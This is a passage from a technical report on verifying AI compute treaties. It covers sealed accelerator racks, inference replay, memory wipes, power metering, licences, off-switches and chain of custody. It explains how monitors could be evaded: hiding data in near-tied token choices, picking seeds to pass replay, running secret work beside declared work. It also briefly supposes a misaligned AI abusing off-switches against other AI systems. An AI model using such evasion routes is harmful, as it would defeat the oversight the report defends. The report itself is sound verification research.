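| Certifying a fake chip | Mostly cut off | Inspectors can examine and seal the real one |
| Stopping the chip on a set date | Survives | The chip needs no outside contact |
| Refusing to sign a firmware fix | Survives | The chip accepts no other signature |
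| Choosing what counters and memory reads show | Survives | This happens inside the accelerator |
| Producing wrong results | Survives | Replay can reveal it only afterwards |

Isolation is least helpful against a chip that stops by default. If the chip's firmware already required an operating licence, isolation would block the renewals and the chip would shut down. A long trial in isolation could reveal a short renewal period, but not a shutdown date several years away.

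The parties would probably want to freeze the firmware at a version they had tested. This prevents a hostile update but leaves in place any flaws that researchers find later. To install a fix, the parties need the vendor's signature, and if the chip has rollback protection, they may be unable to return to the old version.

Firmware could also try to leak the operator's secrets by altering the accelerator's answers. A prover can use the same method to smuggle out the results of secret work, so both sides have reason to check the answers closely.

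### Why the same question gives different answers

Replay tests the accelerator's results without relying on anything its firmware reports. This is difficult because repeating a computation often gives a different output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times through the same software with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

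The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Accelerators split long sums among thousands of arithmetic units, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. A tiny difference occasionally changes which token the model picks, and every later token may then change too.

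DiFR works around this by measuring how far an answer is from what the verifier would have produced. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can regenerate them.

1. The prover records the question, the answer and the seed.
2. The verifier feeds the whole answer through its own copy of the model. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the answer token by token.
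3. At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have picked. If the prover's token is different, the verifier calculates the gap

   δ = z(verifier's token) − z(prover's token)

4. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. Rounding usually causes small gaps, whereas a different model or seed causes larger ones.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between prover and verifier. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits. A variant that compares compressed intermediate results needed only two tokens. However, those intermediate results show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote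 it, so they cannot replace the check on tokens.

The method was weaker when honest runs came from different types of hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the normal variation between A100 and H200 chips was large enough to hide a small change in the randomness setting. A prover with mixed hardware could therefore cheat more easily, unless the verifier matched the hardware of each machine.

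### Forty megabits per second

Any tolerance for rounding leaves room for hidden messages. When two tokens are almost tied, a cheating prover can choose between them to send part of a message, and the verifier will treat the choice as rounding noise.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much data an attacker could hide in a model's output. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the paper's detector reduced this to less than 0.5% of the information in the output. With the detector, stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out about a terabyte of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

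This is a large improvement for a company guarding against thieves, but a treaty might cover much larger sites. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 17.6 bits, and 0.5% of that is roughly 0.1 bits. Suppose a prover can hide 0.1 bits in each token and has 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the rate in Cankaya and colleagues' example cluster. The hidden channel then carries

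0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second

The channel would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, to leak a terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits). It could instead carry 2.3 million uncompressed tokens per second, the full output of more than 1,100 accelerators doing secret work.

Hidden tokens are the largest gap left in the network tap design. They could carry 20,000 times as much data as signals sent by varying the number of packets, which the warden's 10-millisecond schedule limits to about 1,900 bits per second. Checking more answers would help little, because each one would stay within the agreed tolerance.

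*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds a verification system around this limit. The better a permitted computation predicts each output token, the less capacity the output has to carry results from undeclared work. The natural next step is to make the prediction exact.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness is just missing information. In his experiments with unmodified software on Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the conditions stayed the same. The prover has to record five things:

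- the type of accelerator
- the exact model weights
- how the model was divided among accelerators
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests processed together at each step, called the batch size

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per step. The verifier also needs the seed and the token-sampling settings.

The exception was software that uses "atomic" additions, in which arithmetic units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced these additions to particular routines for models with compressed weights. A treaty could require operators to avoid those routines.

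He also showed that the verifier does not need any AI chips. His emulator runs on ordinary processors and copies each rounding step of an Nvidia accelerator. To build it, he tested how the chips calculate functions such as exponentials and stored the results, including a 4-gigabyte table covering every possible 32-bit input to one instruction. He tested the emulator on the two main parts of the layers in a 4-billion-parameter model. It matched four types of Nvidia chip exactly on one part, and on the other it matched all 71 million intermediate values that he compared in a text of 4,000 tokens.

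A Chinese verifier could check work done on Nvidia accelerators by replaying it on Chinese processors. Replay would expose any answer the firmware had altered, provided the verifier sampled it. It would not show which firmware was running. In Cankaya's tests, minor firmware differences did not change the results, and different cards of the same type gave identical results. A match shows that the declared computation produced the answer, but the chip might also have done other work.

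Exact replay can reveal some of that extra work. If a prover adds secret requests to a batch of customers' requests, the change in batch size often changes the rounding of every answer in the batch. But neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size stopped mattering when the model was reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's V4 software deliberately makes results independent of batch size. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require provers to use software without this feature, so that changes in batch size can be detected.

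Replay also changes the hidden-message calculation. Any altered token now causes a mismatch if the verifier checks it, so the prover can no longer spread its message thinly over every answer. It has to alter only a few answers and hope that nobody samples them. If it replaces 0.01% of its answers entirely with hidden data, the channel shrinks from 40 million to about 700,000 bits per second, and sending a terabyte takes 131 days. A daily audit of 3,200 answers has a 27% chance of catching the prover on any one day and a 96% chance within ten days. In ten days, the prover could send only about 76 gigabytes.

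Replay can catch hidden messages only if the prover cannot choose the seeds. Otherwise the prover could try several seeds, keep one whose answer happens to carry its message, and pass every replay. The coin-flip protocol for network taps could supply seeds that neither side controls. The prover's choice of batch size might also carry a little information, so the parties would need rules for that too.

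Emulation is slow, but sampling reduces the amount of computation needed. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Three modern server processors could do this in a day, or about 30 processors if emulation makes the work ten times slower. His most demanding case, with 32,000 exchanges of 100,000 tokens each, would require about 2,750 processors.

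Training is the main gap in this evidence. Cankaya tested only inference, and training software uses atomic additions in more places. He reports that leading developers already prefer alternatives to atomic additions because these make training more stable, but nobody has shown exact emulation of a training run. The emulator also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, a category that includes most leading models, although repeated runs of several such models on the same hardware matched.

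### Proving that the memory is full

Replay only verifies the work that the prover declares, so a prover could still keep a secret model in memory and use it between customers' requests. Asking the firmware what the memory contains would again require trusting the firmware. The verifier can instead set a task that the chip can complete only if its memory contains the right data.

In a memory challenge, the verifier asks for a random piece of data that the prover claims to hold and times the reply. Cankaya puts the delay at about 100 nanoseconds for data in a server's own main memory and 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds for data fetched from another server. A late reply suggests the data were elsewhere. The firmware carries the reply, but it cannot produce data it does not have. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably distinguish one server's memory from another's.

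A memory wipe uses the same principle to show that no room is left for anything else. The verifier makes the prover fill all its memory with unpredictable data, then requests random pieces of it. Sending enough data over the network to fill the 500 terabytes in a rack would take nearly three hours at 400 gigabits per second.

Amodo Design instead generates the data on the machine, as samdorey explains in *Memory Wipes*. The verifier sends a short seed, and the machine computes a long series of hashes, each depending on earlier ones. It keeps only the hashes that would take a long time to recompute. A prover that deleted some of these to make room for a secret model could not recreate them before the deadline.

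Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of main memory as well as an attached drive. It then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators. The server's main processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second, so a cheater could compute 40,900 within a 1-millisecond deadline, fewer than the 65,536 that Amodo set as the minimum needed to recreate a missing piece.

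The difficulty is that the machine computes and discards so many hashes. With one long series, filling 130 gibibytes would take 61 hours and 9.1 × 10^12 hashes, about 2,000 for each one kept. Splitting the memory into chunks with shorter series made this much faster. samdorey estimates 43 minutes for a tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, scaling up from the measurements. This estimate replaces one in an earlier version that had left out part of the security requirement.

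Drives are much slower to wipe. Amodo's one-terabyte drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full wipe, which took over an hour and a half. At that rate, wiping the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take about a day. A monthly wipe would take up 0.1% of the machine's time if it skipped the drives and about 3% if it included them, or less if engineers can fill several drives at once.

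Amodo has not yet wiped a full AI server under attack, and several weaknesses remain.

- A hidden device that hashed only 1.6 times as fast as the server's processor could beat the test at these settings. Real networks reply in much less than a millisecond, so a shorter deadline would widen the margin.
- The verifier has to know how much memory exists. Firmware that reported too little could keep the rest out of the test, so inspectors would need to check the memory chips themselves.
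- All connected machines have to be full at the same time, including network switches, or the prover could move its secret data around during the wipe.
- Amodo expects to leave up to 1 gibibyte unwiped for drivers and the operating system. That is enough for a model of about 2 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

A wipe also provides no evidence about what happens afterwards. Wipes are most useful against long projects such as secret training, because the prover would have to move its half-trained model out of the enclosure before each wipe and back in later.

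### Power use and unexplained time

A power meter outside the accelerator does not depend on the firmware, and Petrie and Aarne point out that falsifying its readings requires physical changes. Estimating the amount of computation from those readings is much harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines a verifier that reads the meter and knows what work the prover has declared. The verifier can rerun that work on its own hardware and measure the energy it takes. But the prover chooses the number format and data for its secret work, and how far the data move within the chip. These choices all affect the energy per operation, and the meter cannot separate their effects.

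The energy per operation depends on the accelerator's firmware and cooling, so the verifier's test machine may not match the prover's. It also depends on the clock speed, which no verifier can currently check. The paper suggests that the card could attest to its own clock speed, which would require trusting the vendor, or that the facility could lock all clocks at an agreed speed. A third option, and the only one that would not rely on the firmware at all, is a sensor that reads the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic signals.

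Cankaya's working paper proposes combining such evidence in a full account of the site's resources. The verifier would simulate how much memory, bandwidth and computing time the declared work should take, and compare this with what the hardware can do. Exact replay makes the simulation more accurate, because the verifier can use rounding errors to identify which software routines the prover ran. Without that check, the prover could declare a slow routine, run a fast one and use the time saved for secret work.

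If 200,000 accelerators have declared work for only 22 hours a day, the other two hours add up to the capacity of more than 16,000 accelerators running full time. Most of the gap might have innocent causes, such as breakdowns and low demand at night. The parties could agree to switch idle accelerators off, because a meter can confirm that a chip has no power much more easily than it can show what a running chip is computing.

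Another approach is to look for the communication that forbidden work needs. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference naturally divides into separate compartments of accelerators, whereas frontier training cannot. If external hardware can show that the compartments stay separate, it could rule out a large secret training run without accounting for every operation. Secret inference within a compartment would still be possible, and the verifier would need replay, wipes and capacity accounting to limit it.

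## Shutting down or only reporting when tampering is detected

When the sensors in an enclosure register a possible break-in, the module has to respond as the parties agreed in advance. It might only leave evidence for an inspector, or it might immediately destroy the accelerator. Harsh responses can restrain a state that no longer cares about getting caught, but they also do the most damage if the alarm is false or someone sets it off on purpose.

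### From a broken seal to a dead chip

| Response | What happens | What it needs from the accelerator | Can engineers add it to existing hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | An inspector finds a broken seal at the next visit | Nothing | Yes |
| Alarm | The module sends a warning | Nothing | Yes, with power and a link out of the site |
| Missing "all OK" | The module's regular messages stop | Nothing | Yes, with power and a link out of the site |
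| Erased keys | The module deletes its secrets and can no longer sign certificates | Nothing, unless the accelerator also has to stop | Yes, for the module's own keys |
| Lapsed licence | The accelerator slows down or stops when its permission runs out | Secure firmware and memory, or a module that controls its data or power | Partly |
| Permanent disablement | The chip never works again | Access to critical circuits, or special parts inside the chip | Only with some methods |

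A mark that inspectors must find is the simplest response to tampering and the slowest. If inspectors visit every 30 days, they find a break-in 15 days late on average. An alarm can arrive within seconds, unless the attacker cuts the cable first. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation. Each message needs a counter or a fresh random number from the verifier, because otherwise the operator could record a message and replay it. Ordinary breakdowns also stop the signal, so this method produces false alarms.

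Erasing keys protects secrets that an intruder might steal and stops the module from signing false certificates. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists erasure as a possible response to tampering with accelerators. But the accelerator still works after the keys are erased, so erasure doesn't stop an operator that has left the treaty and no longer needs certificates from using it.

To stop the chip too, the module has to erase something the chip cannot run without. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the chip needs to start. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the firmware or the chip's tuning values, but warn that one employee of the manufacturer could unlock every device by leaking a working copy of the firmware.

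Three types of method can permanently disable a chip. Electrical overload damages vulnerable circuits, and Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for existing accelerators because the main chip needs no changes. One-way memory cells inside the chip can permanently stop it from working, but the vendor has to design them in. Physical destruction of the chip is more experimental. All three have to work even when the power is off, and act before the attacker can disable the mechanism.

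### Licences that run out

An operating licence, by contrast, lets the other parties shut the chip down after an alarm by not renewing the licence, so nothing has to happen at the moment of tampering.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version for existing chips:

1. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for an unused licence.
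2. It checks the regulator's signature, the device ID and the licence number, which has to be higher than any the chip has used before.
3. It records the number and adds the licence's allowance, measured in clock cycles, to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip needs firmware verification, rollback protection and memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, and Petrie estimated that such licences could be ready within a year. But the parties would again depend on the vendor's firmware, unless the guarantee processor enforced the licence by controlling the chip's data or power.

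Licences do not require an internet connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests delivering them on a physical drive and making renewal conditional on reports about the chip's activity or location. An operator might forge licences, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies as a key enforcement risk, or stockpile them before leaving the treaty. To counter stockpiling, Petrie proposes issuing new licences only when there is evidence that the chip has used its old ones.

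Licences also help when chips disappear. A state could claim that it lost 5,000 accelerators in transit when it had moved them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie point out that if those chips need licences, the other parties can refuse to renew the licences, which restores some confidence even if the loss was genuine.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

A firmware licence has single points of failure, such as the code that checks the signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small "security blocks" inside the accelerator. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as routing data, and stops when its usage allowance reaches zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

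To renew its licence, the block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. The block stores no secret for an attacker to extract, and an old licence cannot be reused because it does not match the new number. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without disrupting the tasks they perform.

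Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this budget is tight once the blocks include protection against glitches and information leaking through power use, and hardware off-switches still need research and development. The design works only in new chips and is meant mainly to resist a covert non-state group with a billion dollars. Resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal.

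The random numbers create another problem for rival states, because a corrupt chip could send parts of a model in their place. If a site has 100,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each, and each block renews once a day, the site sends out a billion 128-bit numbers, or 16 gigabytes, every day. Cankaya thinks covert traffic could be limited to 100 bits per second, which is only about one megabyte a day.

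Petrie also sketches blocks that use an ID and a counter instead of random numbers, because random number generators are hard to check. The licensing authority could predict those values, so licences could enter through a one-way link, with no need to send anything out. The blocks would need permanent memory to keep count.

### Deterring some states and stopping others

Reporting can deter a covert adversary but not an overt one, which may already have expelled the inspectors. Against an overt adversary, the module has to stop the accelerators or make them useless, and even that mostly just delays their use. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state openly breaking a treaty could assign thousands of experts to find flaws. If it had 100 teams that each needed a day to disarm one enclosure, freeing 100,000 accelerators would take 1,000 days if each had its own enclosure, but only two weeks if each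 enclosure held a rack of 72. A flaw in the module's software could free them all at once. If some attempts to disarm enclosures fail and destroy the hardware, the state also loses some of the accelerators it wanted to seize.

### Two false alarms a year

The harm from false alarms depends on the response. Suppose a data centre has 2,000 sealed racks, and each rack raises one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation. The site then has

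2,000 × (1 / 1,000) = 2 false alarms a year

If false alarms are independent, about one year in seven has none, and another one in seven has four or more. Real attacks are probably much rarer than false alarms. If a real attack triggers an alarm once every ten years, 20 out of 21 alarms are false.

The table compares the consequences, assuming that a rack costs $4 million and that inspectors clear an isolated false alarm in three days. It also covers a case where a shared cause, such as an earthquake or a faulty update, triggers false alarms on 200 racks at once and inspectors can clear ten racks a day.

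| Response | Two separate false alarms | 200 false alarms at once |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Two inspections, with no lost work | 200 inspections, with no lost work |
| Suspension | Six rack-days lost | About 2,100 rack-days lost over 20 days |
| Destruction | $8 million of hardware lost | $800 million of hardware lost |

False alarms that happen separately are tolerable under all three responses. Six rack-days are less than 0.001% of the site's yearly total, and its 144,000 accelerators would have about 25,000 ordinary failures a year at the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training. Even destroying two racks costs 0.1% of the hardware's price. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would typically tolerate an added cost of 1–2%.

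The shared cause makes automatic destruction hard to accept. Suspended racks can all return to service within weeks, but destroyed ones need replacing, and the operator may suspect sabotage.

The rate of one false alarm per 1,000 rack-years is an assumption, and sensor design could change it greatly. Petrie and Aarne suggest several sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling one. If each rack had ten such sensors and each gave one false alarm per 1,000 years, the site would have 20 false alarms a year. Requiring two sensors to agree would remove most of these, but an attacker would then need to disable fewer sensors.

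### The shutdown function as a weapon

Some of Nvidia's objections to kill switches also apply to a treaty module. Nvidia argued that kill switches create single points of failure, and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Designing the module jointly addresses the complaint about secrecy, because both sides know that the kill switch exists, but someone could still misuse it.

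A rival could refuse to renew licences during a crisis. A hacker could destroy the signing keys, which would permanently disable every chip that depends on them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the possibility that a misaligned AI could use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems. If tampering triggers automatic destruction, an intruder could set it off just by drilling into the enclosure, without having to defeat it.

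The most common response is to require approval from several parties. Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. A single stolen key would then be useless, but the number of signatures required also determines who can shut down whom. The table shows the options for five states.

| Signatures needed to renew | States needed to block renewal | Can a state renew its own licences? |
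|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Yes, alone |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Only with two others |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Only with all the others |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a group of major states could be enough to license a chip, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips could be disabled. This protects well against abuse and still works against smugglers. But each major state could keep its own chips running after breaking the treaty, so the licence would not restrain the states that matter most. If there are only two rival blocs, the scheme has to let both shut down each other's chips or let neither do so.

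Changing the rules raises the same problem. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, all approving states have to sign new rules, which expire after perhaps three months. If negotiations fail, a majority can extend the old rules, so no single state can use the expiry date as leverage over the others. However, a group of states could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions.

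Shutdown could be controlled locally, so that a remote hacker has nothing to connect to. The module could accept licences only through a one-way link or on a drive that the operator's staff carry in, and the same staff could switch off the power after an alarm. Local control would not protect against a rival that refuses to sign licences, and a state leaving the treaty would tell its staff to leave the power on.

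Delays give the parties time to settle a dispute or repair a broken connection. For embedded off-switches, Petrie suggests licences that last for days. But a delay also helps a state that is leaving the agreement. At peak speed, a site with 100,000 H100s would need almost six days to perform 10^26 operations, while one with 100,000 Rubin accelerators would need about 16 hours. A three-month licence would leave time for many forbidden training runs.

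The last reply is a minimum service that nobody can revoke. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND proposal in which chips without a licence fall back to 1% of their performance. Aarne and Petrie would instead permit any computation on small clusters with slow connections, or let models that the parties have already approved as safe keep running. Keeping approved models running would protect hospitals or banks that depend on them, which 1% of normal speed would not.

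A minimum also lets a cheater keep computing. At 1% speed, 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about 19 months. Petrie and Aarne add that if the fallback version has a security flaw, the parties cannot fix it without the users' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie expect such a minimum to be very difficult to build into early devices.

The political objection remains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote disablement as politically speculative because many states would refuse to give others such leverage. The IAEA, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, cannot switch off a member's reactors. Shared cryptographic approval also has no prototype, and its designers have not decided what happens when a signatory does not respond.

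### Verification-only and rule-enforcing agreements

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of treaty based on flexHEG. In a verification-only agreement, modules certify what the accelerators do, and the other states retaliate if one breaks the rules or stops providing evidence. In a rule-enforcing agreement, the modules block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone. A state could still leave by manufacturing unrestricted chips, but this would take time and give the others a chance to react.

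To examine which agreement would last, Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that can either keep the agreement or secretly break it. Keeping it is worth 1 to each bloc. If one bloc cheats and the other finds out, both race to build advanced AI. Winning the race is worth U, while losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe that harms both. D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and W is the chance that the first to cheat wins if it does not. Neither bloc gains by cheating if

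U × (1 − D) × W < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that U is at most 1.5 and D is at least 10%. The agreement is then stable as long as W is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. They base D partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They set D higher than 5% because an uncontrolled race would be riskier and could also lead to war.

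The result is sensitive to U. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold for W falls to 56%, although raising D to a third brings it back to 75%. If D is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile in the model. The paper gives the cut-off for D as 1/U, but its inequality gives 1 − 1/U. When U is 1.5, the correct cut-off is 33%, not 67%.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable than a rule-enforcing agreement. If the other bloc discovers cheating quickly, it can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips, so W stays close to 50%. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, which is less than 1. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, a bloc that secretly learned to disable the modules could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. If this raised W to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08. The cheater could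 also refuse to sign any update that would lift those restrictions.

With verification alone, both blocs keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse could start a sudden race. If a few hours of forbidden work could give one bloc a decisive advantage, even fast detection would come too late. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find this plausible.

The model's numbers are guesses. It treats defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe, which makes cheating look less attractive than it probably is. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for W would fall from 74% to 68%. The model also assumes that both blocs start level. A bloc already far ahead might prefer to race, though Aarne and Petrie suggest that its rival could offer concessions to keep it in the agreement.

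The comparison is more useful than the exact threshold because it shows that a stronger shutdown mechanism can make an agreement less stable if one side might secretly defeat it. But the case for verification depends on fast detection, and evidence from the network taps described earlier is checked only after the work has run.

### Reporting first and restricting later

Treaty proposals differ on whether to include a shutdown function. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four include kill switches, three include licences delivered through firmware, and two include neither.

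Koopmanschap and Barten favour a graduated approach. Inspectors and instruments monitor the accelerators while they run. If monitoring cannot provide enough assurance, the operator switches the hardware off and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. As a last resort, the whole site shuts down. Shutting down is simple when the chips are gathered in monitored facilities, because the operator can cut the power to all of them from one place.

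A sealed rack could follow a similar sequence:

1. When a sensor triggers, the module erases its own keys and its "all OK" messages stop.
2. The rack loses its encrypted links to the rest of the cluster, so it cannot contribute to a large training run through them. Its accelerators remain undamaged.
3. If inspectors find a harmless cause, they install new keys and the rack returns to work.
4. If the operator refuses the inspection, or many racks raise alarms together, the other parties stop renewing licences for the site.

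The number of alarms can help the parties decide when to move to the last step. At a rate of two false alarms a year, three would occur in the same week by chance only about once in 2,000 years. A shared cause could still set off all three, or a saboteur could trigger them on purpose, but the damage would be lost working time rather than hardware.

This sequence works well against a covert adversary, which risks exposure at the first step. It is weaker against a state that openly leaves the agreement, because that state can use the time before its licences lapse to open the racks and rewire the accelerators to bypass their interlocks. Designing the accelerators so that they cannot start without the erased keys would partly fix this weakness, but would require either new chips or the vendor's help.

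## Custody, inspections and disputes over sealed hardware

Seals, alarms and off-switches help only if inspectors know where the hardware is. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could divert properly made modules to a secret data centre and break into them there, or tamper with modules in a known data centre. To prevent this, the parties need a chain of custody, a continuous record of where each device has been and who had access to it.

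*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts custody rules for AI chips under a treaty led by the United States and China. Each state would register the location, type and serial number of the accelerators in any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and update the register every 90 days. Moving an accelerator would require 14 days' notice and approval from a joint technical body. The paper calls its numbers best guesses.

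*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes starting the chip register at the factory and warns that it could become merely symbolic without routine checks. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the locations and owners of randomly sampled chips, from manufacture to destruction.

### One rack from delivery to destruction

The table follows a rack in the prover's data centre. It combines the draft agreement's rules with the inspectors' duties in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and uses plausible choices where these leave gaps.

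| Stage | Who is present | Who holds what | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Inspectors from both sides | The prover owns the rack, which waits in a cage with two locks | Serial numbers and the state of the transport seals |
| Installation | The prover's technicians and both sides' inspectors | Each side supplies the monitoring processors it relies on | Photographs of every tray and a map of the cables |
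| Sealing | Inspectors from both sides | Each side keeps the photograph of its own seal | The time, and commitments to the photographs |
| Operation | Guards from both sides, outside the enclosure | The prover keeps its data, and the verifier keeps the hashes | Everyone who approaches the rack, and every alarm |
| Repair | The prover's technicians and both sides' inspectors | Failed parts go into the two-lock cage | The reason for opening, the parts exchanged and the new seals |
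| Removal | Inspectors from both sides, at both ends of the journey | The prover keeps ownership, and both sides seal the crate | The route, destination and arrival |
| Destruction | Inspectors from both sides and the technical body | Nobody keeps usable parts without permission | Serial numbers, the method and a signed certificate |

Both sides could sign each log entry and include in it a hash of the previous entry. If someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match the hash in the next one, and each side would have its own copy of the log to compare.

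Under the draft agreement, a broken accelerator counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Otherwise, a state could declare working chips broken and move them to a secret site. The rule complicates ordinary repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that many failures need repair by the vendor. Sending a part to the vendor would count as a transfer, so the shipment would have to wait 14 days. It would also give the part to a company that one side may not trust.

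Inspectors would probably learn few secrets by walking through a data centre. Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors would mostly see what they came to check, such as the building's layout and how the machines are connected. The researchers advise states to keep military equipment away from AI hardware so that inspections do not expose that equipment.

### Where to put the racks

The location determines who can seize the hardware if the agreement collapses.

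| Location | Who could seize the racks | The prover's main worry | The verifier's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover's country | The prover | Foreign inspectors on its territory | The prover controls the building and can expel inspectors |
| Third state | The host | Theft of its secrets, or pressure from the host | The host may favour the prover |
| Mutual exchange | Each side could seize the other's | Its models run on its rival's territory | Its own racks are equally exposed |

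A state could guard its own racks abroad as it guards an embassy, but Harack and colleagues note that the host could still take the site by force and could restrict which people and equipment enter. In their proposal for a neutral data centre, nothing would normally enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the site. Using several neutral sites in different countries would stop any one host from threatening a shutdown to win concessions.

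Keeping hardware abroad also discourages withdrawal, because a departing state might lose it. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could gradually move more of their accelerators to neutral territory, in step with each other. Hosting each other's accelerators would have a similar effect without needing a neutral host, but each side's models would be within its rival's reach. This arrangement would therefore suit racks that run publicly available models, which contain few secrets.

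Most racks would probably start in the prover's country, because the data centres are already there. The draft agreement suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

### How often a sealed rack needs repair

Every repair breaks the seals and gives someone access to the hardware. The failure rates used so far come from Meta's Llama 3 training, in which 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Data Center Dynamics, *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*). This is one interruption per 50,700 accelerator-hours, which Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* rounds to 50,000. At that rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would have an interruption about every 29 days (50,000 / 72 ≈ 694 hours).

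Some interruptions would not require breaking the seals, because they come from software or a restart fixes them. Meta (2025) attributes just over 66% of its interruptions to hardware. *Leto* (2026), which presents a system for resuming training after failures, cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. It also cites a study of 256 accelerators in which restarting the software resolved 73% of failures.

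| Assumption | Time between repairs to one rack | Repairs per day at a site with 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Every interruption needs a repair | 29 days | 35 |
| Restarts fix 22.7% | 37 days | 27 |
| Only hardware causes need a repair (66%) | 44 days | 23 |
| Restarts fix 73% | 107 days | 9 |
| 2–5% of trays fail each month | 34–84 days | 12–30 |

The last row assumes that IBM's monthly hardware failure rate of 2–5%, as *ReviveMoE* reports it, applies to each of a rack's 18 trays.

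Newer evidence does not settle whether the failure rate has changed since 2024. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes among 100,000 accelerators, which is again one per 50,000 accelerator-hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 accelerators where hardware caused 78% of interruptions. Faults in the accelerators' computing circuits were once the main cause but fell to 7.4% after engineers isolated the faulty machines. However, memory faults may be becoming more common. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

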